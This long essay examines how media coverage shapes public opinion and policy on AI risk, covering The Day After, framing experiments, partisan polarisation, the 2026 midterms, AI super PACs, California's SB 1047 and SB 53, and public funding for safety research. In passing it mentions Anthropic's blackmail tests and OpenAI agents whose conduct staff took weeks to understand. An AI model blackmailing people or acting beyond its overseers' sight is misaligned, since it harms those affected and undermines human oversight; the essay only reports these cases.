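*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) was the first empirical test of agenda-setting. McCombs and Shaw quoted an earlier scholar, Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main problems the government should work on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then measured how much space or time nine newspapers, magazines and television networks gave to each issue. The more prominent an issue was in the news, the more often voters named it, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

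The correlation covers only a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw admitted that it did not prove their theory. A war could have both worried voters and filled the front pages, and editors may choose subjects they know their readers care about. In the theory's favour, voters who leaned towards a candidate mostly shared the priorities of the news as a whole, rather than those of the stories about their own side.

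King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, dealt with the problem of cause by experiment. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let chance decide in which week they ran stories on an agreed subject. In the weeks with the stories, people wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about that area of policy, an increase of about 63% of one normal day's volume. Spread over seven days, that is

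62.7% ÷ 7 ≈ 9%.

A 9% rise is still a lot for a few small outlets to cause, but people can post about a subject without ranking it above the cost of living.

Social media posts can also make it look as if people have changed their minds when they haven't. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The tone became more critical, mainly because sceptics joined the discussion later, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. If 70% of the first 1,000 users are positive and 40% of the next 1,000 are, the positive share falls from 70% to 55% even though nobody has changed their mind. A wave of alarmed posts about AI agents could likewise come from new people joining the discussion.

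### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on people in Kansas. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched, and that 62% of households watching television at that hour had it on. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and their opponents feared it would. Some doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but telephone hotlines were mostly quiet.

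Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. It did not transform their views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war. The only surprising change was in President Reagan's favour. His secretary of state, George Shultz, may have contributed to this change by appearing on ABC straight after the film to argue that it supported the government's policy.

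Overpeck also reports that support for a freeze did not change. But as many as eight in ten Americans had already supported one in polls by 1982, so support had little room to grow, much like support for AI guardrails today.

Answers to other questions changed more. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on their minds after the broadcast, and they were more likely to say they would do something to oppose it. But they also felt less able to help prevent it and had less wish to survive it. Many of these changes occurred among people who had not seen the film, so the publicity around it probably mattered too. Relations with the Soviet Union were also tense at the time, and other news may have caused some of the change. Together, the surveys fit the theory of agenda-setting well,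 because people paid more attention to nuclear war but kept their opinions about what the government should do.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) lists the film of the same name among the events that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) partly supports this. On 10 October he wrote that he had watched a tape of the film at Camp David and that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

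On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and wrote that the government would "take it over" as an argument for carrying on as before. The same entry mentions two other things that could have changed his mind. He had just had a "most sobering" briefing on plans for nuclear war, and he had come to think that Soviet leaders were truly afraid of an American attack. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan kept deploying new missiles in Europe, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year.

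The film clearly moved Reagan, but we can't tell from his diary whether it changed what he did. The diary does show that officials prepared for a change in public opinion, which never came. A film or news story can influence a government without persuading many voters, because politicians respond to what they expect voters to feel. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about its agents even though polls had hardly changed.

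There is little evidence that elites are easier to persuade than other people. The AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* hardly changed their views after reading articles warning about AI risk, even though they generally liked the articles, especially an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If media do affect policy more through elites than through the public, it is probably because elites have more power, so fewer of them need to change their minds.

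### A film and a book about AI

No recent work about AI has been tested as thoroughly for its effect on opinion as *The Day After*. The nearest equivalent is the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered on 27 January 2026. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes how Sam Altman calmly tells the film-makers, both expectant fathers, that he is not scared and that his own child is due in March. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that a panel of professors who discussed the film after a screening agreed that it brought together diverse voices but amplified hype.

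Nobody seems to have published a survey of viewers before and after the film. Slashdot reported in early April that 6,948 people had signed up on the film's website. Many of them were probably already worried about AI, so the figure is a better measure of how many people the film organised than of how many it persuaded.

The best evidence on how a book affects opinion comes from the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, where the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several reasons to treat this rise with caution. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the paper used the midpoint of each, so a few people near the middle changing their answers could move the median straight from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5%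 to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. None of the self-described experts became more worried, but there were only ten of them.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who responded to the same statement in a 2024 survey. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second.

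Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the change came from the arguments. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may give a higher number out of politeness, even anonymously. The speaker, Nate Soares, also co-wrote both the book and the paper, though the moderator put counterarguments to him for much of the conversation. The results suggest that an hour of discussion can raise interested newcomers' estimates by about ten points, at least immediately afterward.

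### Words, subjects and personal stories

According to *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), agenda-setting came closer to framing as researchers moved from studying how much coverage an issue gets to studying which aspects of it the coverage stresses. A frame can be a single word. For example, critics of the phrase "rogue AI" think it makes people blame the agents instead of the company that built them.

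*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms matters less than critics fear. In the experiment, 718 Americans read articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the articles described the systems in human terms, for instance as thinking and making decisions, and the rest gave the same facts in mechanical language. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to almost every question, including how responsible developers are for harm. But the articles were neutral introductions, and wording may matter more in a report of an accident, where readers are looking for someone to blame.

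The choice of subject seems to make more difference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each question showed four of the messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling. With 15 questions per person, each message came up about

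15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. The team thinks people avoid thinking about death and have trouble relating to a danger outside their own experience.

These scores are relative, so one theme had to come last whether all 18 messages would have changed people's minds or none would. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their opinion or signed a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The team wants to mobilise the public, which may explain some of its confidence but is no reason to reject its data. The team says *The Day After* succeeded in changing opinion and policy, but the 1983 surveys support only a rise in attention.

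A more personal story might overcome the problem of distance. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about how a future event might affect their own lives. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to research training, used it to write about something unrelated, or read a professional story about medical research. A second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design for a cyberattack on satellites.

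| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

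If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means that about 71% of the people who wrote a story supported satellite security more strongly than the average person who read one. For science funding, the figure is only 56%. The difference may be partly because the team asked a fuller set of questions in the second experiment. In the first experiment, support for science funding rose among people who knew little about it and hardly moved among the rest.

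Vivid stories seem to achieve less on climate change, a much more familiar subject. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test in which imaginary letters from 2050 increased readers' empathy with people living then, but did not detectably increase support for climate policy or donations. Testing AI models is probably closer to satellite security, because few voters know how it works. If so, advocates may find it easier to win support for testing than to change opinions of AI in general.

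### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics worry that warnings about extinction make people forget the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third were conducted in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

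In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points, the same as if a quarter of readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, and the rise was 0.31 points. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made, that rise could have been due to chance.

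Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction became slightly more likely to think that AI could cause present harms. The best evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms comes from the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. Participants generally considered present harms more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

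So a few headlines about extinction probably don't distract individual readers much. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show whether such stories distract funders and regulators.

### Fear of AI and respect for safety work

People who become more afraid of AI may not think better of those who try to make it safe. In one of the few studies to ask about both, Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI, including one about Anthropic's blackmail tests. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if the readers' confidence had changed as if it had not.

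The drop may not be real, though, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading to avoid repetition. For example, they first asked how far testing could eliminate flaws, and later how far it could prevent unexpected outcomes. The later questions may describe harder tasks. The same problem visibly affected the questions on loss of control, where average agreement fell in all five groups, including the one that had just read about the dangers. The other four groups answered the same questions about testing, so comparing the drop among the 97 with the change in those groups would remove most of the problem.

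If the drop is real, people who think today's tests are weak might want to pay for better ones, or they might decide that testing is pointless. Both reactions can occur together, since the audience of *The Day After* became more willing to act and less hopeful that acting would help. In the flood experiment in Malawi, people valued preparedness as much as relief once they learned that preparedness had worked. So a warning about AI might help safety researchers more if it also described a fault they had found and fixed.

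The studies differ in how close they come to measuring respect for this kind of work:

| Study | What it measured | Does it measure respect for safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | How capable AI seems of causing harm, and how likely and serious the harm would be | No, only fear |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Estimated risk, confidence in the estimate, and priority for reducing the risk | No, mainly fear |
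| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which warnings people find most compelling | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Views of AI, and confidence that testing works | Partly |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Support for satellite security, including spending on it and opposition to cuts | Yes, but for a different kind of prevention |

None of them asked whether people admire safety researchers, trust them, or would give them the power to delay a product.

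The press could affect such views directly. Morton Mintz's front-page story about Frances Kelsey made a drug reviewer a national heroine, but coverage of AI safety researchers has sometimes been unfavorable. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people judge large risks, gives two examples from 2023. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said claims about the danger "sound closer to a religion than research".

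Two hostile articles are too few to show how newspapers usually portray safety researchers, and the coverage may have changed since companies and governments began to employ many of them. Researchers have analysed how headlines describe AI, but no one seems to have published a count of how often the press presents safety researchers as experts, campaigners or cranks. Researchers could make this count using a random sample of articles, with two people classifying each mention separately to check that they agree.

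### How large and how lasting the effects are

A few minutes of reading about catastrophe can raise worry about AI by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Messages can change people's support for a policy more than this when the subject is new to them and the danger feels personal, but they have little or no effect when people already have firm opinions. In all these cases, people were asked right after seeing the message, so the effects are probably close to the largest that one such message will have.

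There is little evidence on how long the effects last. Overpeck reports that six months after *The Day After* aired, one high-school student said the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, while another said he and his friends had tired of the film within days. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that existing attitudes and limited attention have historically made it hard to change many people's opinions for long.

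Repetition may help. Suppose that a news story raises someone's worry by 0.25 points and that half of the effect fades each week. A person who reads one such story every week will be, just after each reading,

0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5

points more worried than before. If the stories stop, less than 0.1 of those points will remain after three weeks. The rate of fading is invented, and the tenth story probably has less effect than the first. But if the effects do fade at anything like this rate, even months of heavy coverage will leave little lasting worry behind.

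## Does worry about AI turn into votes, laws and research money?

Worry about AI can have lasting effects even if it fades within weeks, as long as politicians pass a law or fund an institute before then. Political scientists give two accounts of how voters and politicians influence each other. In one, voters form opinions and politicians follow them to get re-elected. In the other, politicians take positions and voters adopt those of their own party. Campaigners should try to persuade the public if the first account is right, but if the second is right, a few party leaders matter more, and one hostile president can undo years of persuasion.

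### How often majorities get what they want

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested the first account in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific changes in US policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. The government made about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority supported, and only about 43% of those that 80% of the public supported.

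Gilens and Page also estimated whose support mattered:

chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × average citizens + 0.76 × affluent citizens + 0.56 × interest groups,

where each group's support runs from 0 to 1, and "affluent" means richer than about 90% of the population. The coefficient for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This suggests that majority support is often not enough, but many newspapers went too far in taking it to mean that the United States is an oligarchy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. When two groups agree so often, it is hard to determine statistically which of them the government listened to. Page and Robert Shapiro had also found, in *Effects of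 Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), that policy followed changes in opinion more closely on salient issues, and AI is still far down most voters' lists of priorities.

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 78% of voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. A typical proposal with that much support has a little over a 40% chance of becoming federal policy within four years.

### How party leaders change opinions

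John Zaller gave the standard version of the second account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no fixed opinion on most issues. They pick up arguments from politicians and the press, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. In simplified form,

P(adopts a view) = P(hears it) × P(accepts it, having heard it).

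People who follow politics closely hear more arguments, but they are also better at spotting the other party's. The following invented figures apply this to Republican voters who hear a Democratic senator warn about AI, or hear President Trump dismiss the warning:

| How closely the voter follows politics | Hears the message | Accepts the senator's warning | Adopts the warning | Accepts Trump's dismissal | Adopts the dismissal |
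|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 60% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Closely | 90% | 20% | 18% | 80% | 72% |

The senator does best among Republicans who pay some attention, and Trump does best among those who pay the most. Attentive Democrats would move the other way. So the best-informed voters are the first to divide when leaders disagree, and they unite when leaders agree.

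Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested party cues in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some Republicans that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. On average, Republicans moved towards the position they were told he held. The effect was strongest among those who knew little about politics, which fits Zaller's formula because the experiment made sure that everyone heard the cue.

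Evidence can still persuade people whose party leader takes the opposite view. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, 2023) tested arguments on 24 issues. Learning their leader's position often changed people's opinions, but an argument against that position persuaded them about as much as it did when they hadn't been told the position. A Republican who has heard Trump call AI risk a hoax may therefore start out more sceptical but still respond to a good account of what OpenAI's agents did.

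### The warning from climate change

Climate change was once a much less partisan subject in the United States. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap traced the change through Gallup polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), and Pew Research Center has followed a different question since:

| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun (Gallup) | 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 points |
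| The same | 2010 | about 70% | about 29% | 41 points |
| Climate change is a major threat to the country (Pew) | 2013 | 58% | 22% | 36 points |
| The same | 2022 | 78% | 23% | 55 points |

The evidence for global warming grew stronger throughout this period, so new science cannot explain why Republicans became more doubtful after 2001. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012). They found that political leaders' statements and votes explained changes in public concern much better than extreme weather or scientific reports did.

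Republican leaders may not deserve all the blame for the partisan split over climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), found that news stories carried climate messages from Democrats much more often than denials from Republicans. Republican voters seem to have reacted against Democrats as well as followed their own side. If so, a cause can lose one party's voters simply because the other party adopts it enthusiastically.

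Polarisation also makes laws less durable. In 2022 Congress passed the largest American climate law so far, the Inflation Reduction Act, with no Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of the law's tax credits for clean energy.

### Is AI risk becoming partisan?

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Pew has asked Americans, with slightly different wording in 2021, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

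| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% |

Most of the rise in worry came before either party had a settled position on AI, so party cues probably caused little of it. The new gap opened because Democrats became more worried while Republicans changed little. Similarly, on YouGov's question about the end of humanity, worry has risen 19 points among liberals since 2023 and has not changed among conservatives. This looks more like climate opinion after 2013 than in the decade before, when Republican belief fell sharply.

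President Trump has since given Republicans a reason to worry less about AI. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". A day later he called AI risk a hoax and the alarm a "sick conspiracy". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the Russia investigation. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes his claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

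This is close to an ideal party cue because it is simple and personal, and it links a new subject to old disputes on which Republicans already have a position.

Trump's policy has been less consistent than his posts. Around June he signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some of the companies' models, according to ABC News. Before his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Two days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

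Members of Congress have not divided neatly by party either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes several more recent proposals:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain a way to shut them down, and let federal officials step in if a system is causing harm.
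- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents.
- The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican senator John Kennedy, would also have required a shutdown mechanism. The Senate blocked it in September.

These bills show concern in both parties, but a member can sponsor a bill without doing much to get it passed. The bills also favour kill switches over research. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC News that the talk of kill switches shows how "nontechnical" some people are, and he wants compulsory monitoring instead. He has a point, since somebody has to notice that an agent is misbehaving before switching it off. OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

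Republican voters still seem to support AI rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports two polls by the firm Change Research that asked people to choose between stricter rules and competitiveness. In March 2025, majorities in both parties chose stricter rules. In April 2026, when the question mentioned losing the lead to China, more Republicans still favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz does not describe this as a majority, so Republican support may have slipped below half, but the questions differed and Swartz gives no percentages by party.

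Trump's posts can't have turned most Republicans against safety standards, at least not at once. Quinnipiac's poll ten days afterwards still found 86% support for independent safety standards. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, and every single person outside the party supported the standards, Republican support would have to be at least

(86 − 70) ÷ 30 ≈ 53%.

The real figure was surely higher, because some Democrats and independents must have said no. So fear of AI is becoming partisan, but support for safety standards is much less so. Republican support for compulsory testing was 72% in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. A fall in that support would be the clearest sign that AI is becoming a partisan issue like climate change.

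Partisanship matters more now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that NBC projected on election night that Democrats would win at least 258 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an AI law that Trump opposed would still need votes from about 32 House Republicans and enough Republican senators.

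### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

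Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

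The race-by-race results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
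| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts kept his seat |

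The amounts vary slightly by source. White puts the South Carolina spending at nearly $4.1 million, and Sledge puts the two networks' total in the New York primary at $21.3 million.

Neither network can claim the New York result as support for its policy. Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost even though his supporters outspent the industry's campaign by almost two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voting against Bores did not mean voting against the policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thinks the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

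The industry's money may have influenced politicians more than it influenced voters. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that the legislator who wrote an earlier one faced an $8 million campaign against him. The threat of a similar campaign can deter legislators even if most voters like the bill, and no poll would measure that effect.

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. White explains that crypto and AI groups also give small sums to near-certain winners, which earns some goodwill and raises the share of their candidates who win. This makes a network's overall win rate nearly meaningless.

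### What the results cannot prove

Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That interpretation suits Public First, but Republicans were losing across the country. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, including those in Kansas and South Carolina. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) describes how candidates with rich supporters and no particular link to the AI dispute also did badly.

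Suppose that in such a year a Republican in a close race has an 80% chance of losing, and that voters' anger about AI money would raise this to 85%. If five Republicans with AI money all lose, the odds that the anger mattered go up by a factor of only

(0.85 ÷ 0.80)⁵ ≈ 1.35.

Even this is too generous, because it treats the five races as independent when the same national mood affected all of them.

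A better test would compare how far the vote shifted in districts with AI money and in similar districts without it. Researchers would also need to know what the advertisements were about, since a super PAC funded by AI investors can attack a candidate over another issue. Primaries are not affected by the national swing between the parties, but by July they had not given a clear answer either. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that month that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

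The same caution applies to claims that voters chose AI safety. After the election, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech", and cited his group's poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. But few people oppose safety when a pollster mentions it, so the poll doesn't show that the issue decided votes.

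### Where the worry went

Voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures, but also reports that opponents won nearly everywhere.

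These towns are not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because opponents have organised or a council is already worried, so the national rate of opposition is probably lower than 40 in 41. Still, few local causes win so consistently, and these voters accepted that their towns might lose investment, so the votes are better evidence of commitment than a poll.

The voters' reasons for rejecting data centers had little to do with AI safety work. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives pollution as another reason, which Black environmental groups had been fighting for years.

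Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres also helped Democrats in important races for Congress. Democrats won both the Senate seat and the governorship in Texas, where the new senator, James Talarico, had promised to end a sales tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the exemption could cost the state about $3.3 billion. One per cent of that would be $33 million, a large sum for AI testing, but schools are more likely to benefit, because the local organiser Ruddock quotes contrasted the tax break with school closures.

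Other worries about AI have led to different laws:

| Worry | What politicians did | What AI safety work gained |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Local restrictions, and promises to end tax breaks | Almost nothing directly, though fewer data centres could slow development |
| Children | A federal law of May 2025 against sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes; a Californian law of October 2025 on companion chatbots | Some work on making consumer products safer |
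| Jobs | A Senate bill that would make companies report layoffs due to AI; a question about automation on New York's layoff forms | Nothing |
| Misuse and loss of control | State laws in California, New York and Illinois; several unpassed bills in Congress | Legal duties for developers, and audits in one state |

Laws that protect children from AI address harms with recognisable victims, and almost no one openly opposes them. The House passed the law on sexual images by 409 votes to 2. More people worry about jobs than about extinction, but the obvious remedies are retraining, benefits or limits on automation, none of which requires hiring people to test AI models.

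This mixture helps explain the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, others states' rights, and others were worried about catastrophic risks. They could all oppose the ban, but they would not necessarily vote for the same law. This coalition helps supporters of AI safety work defend existing rules, but it will be less useful when they ask for money.

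### How California got its law

California is a good place to study what influences politicians, because its legislature passed two AI safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener, and the same governor vetoed one and signed the other.

The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and undergo annual audits. In May 2024 a poll for one of its sponsors found that 77% of Californian voters wanted compulsory safety tests. A later poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described the bill less favourably and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Among experts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm also opposed it.

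The bill passed the legislature comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on what the state should do.

The experts' final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, ways to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along these lines in July. Anthropic endorsed it in September, and industry opposition was much weaker than before. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

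Public opinion is the least likely explanation for the different outcome, because nothing suggests that Californians became much keener on AI safety during that year. The experts mattered a good deal because they gave Newsom a politically safe set of proposals, which Li's involvement made harder to dismiss as alarmist. Organised groups also mattered. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill and kept it alive, while the companies' resistance helped determine how strict it could be. These influences can't be completely separated, since the companies objected less partly because the experts had recommended milder rules.

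The public probably still had some influence. Legislators passed both bills by wide margins, which would have been harder if voters disliked the idea. But general public support only made it possible to act. It didn't determine what the bills said, and people who followed the issue closely worked out the details. This resembles what Gilens and Page would predict, except that the affluent and the organised groups were divided.

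In New York, too, the governor signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. In both states, the large majority of the public that wanted an AI safety law got one, but only in a form that many of the companies could accept.

### Public money for safety research

Governments do not publish a single figure for spending on AI safety research, so the best available measure is how much they give to the organizations that do it.

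The American testing agency had $10 million for 2024. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million for 2025 but did not get it, and for 2026 Congress again allowed up to $10 million. After inflation, that is a small cut from 2024, even though the models became far more capable over those two years. The AI super PACs spent nearly eight times that $10 million on a single election cycle. Trump's executive order gave the government more testing to do, but a president cannot increase an agency's budget without Congress.

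Britain has done much more. Its AI Security Institute began with £100 million meant to last several years, but by 2025 it described its budget as about £66 million a year. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. The fund had grown to £27 million by early 2026, but a large part of the increase came from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. These contributions are a substantial addition to funding for neglected research, but they make a public programme partly dependent on OpenAI, whose models the institute tests.

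In July 2025, the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating AI risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks. It hoped to raise €20 billion, about 2,200 times as much, for giant AI computing centres. The €9 million excludes the salaries of the Commission's own staff and grants from its general research programmes.

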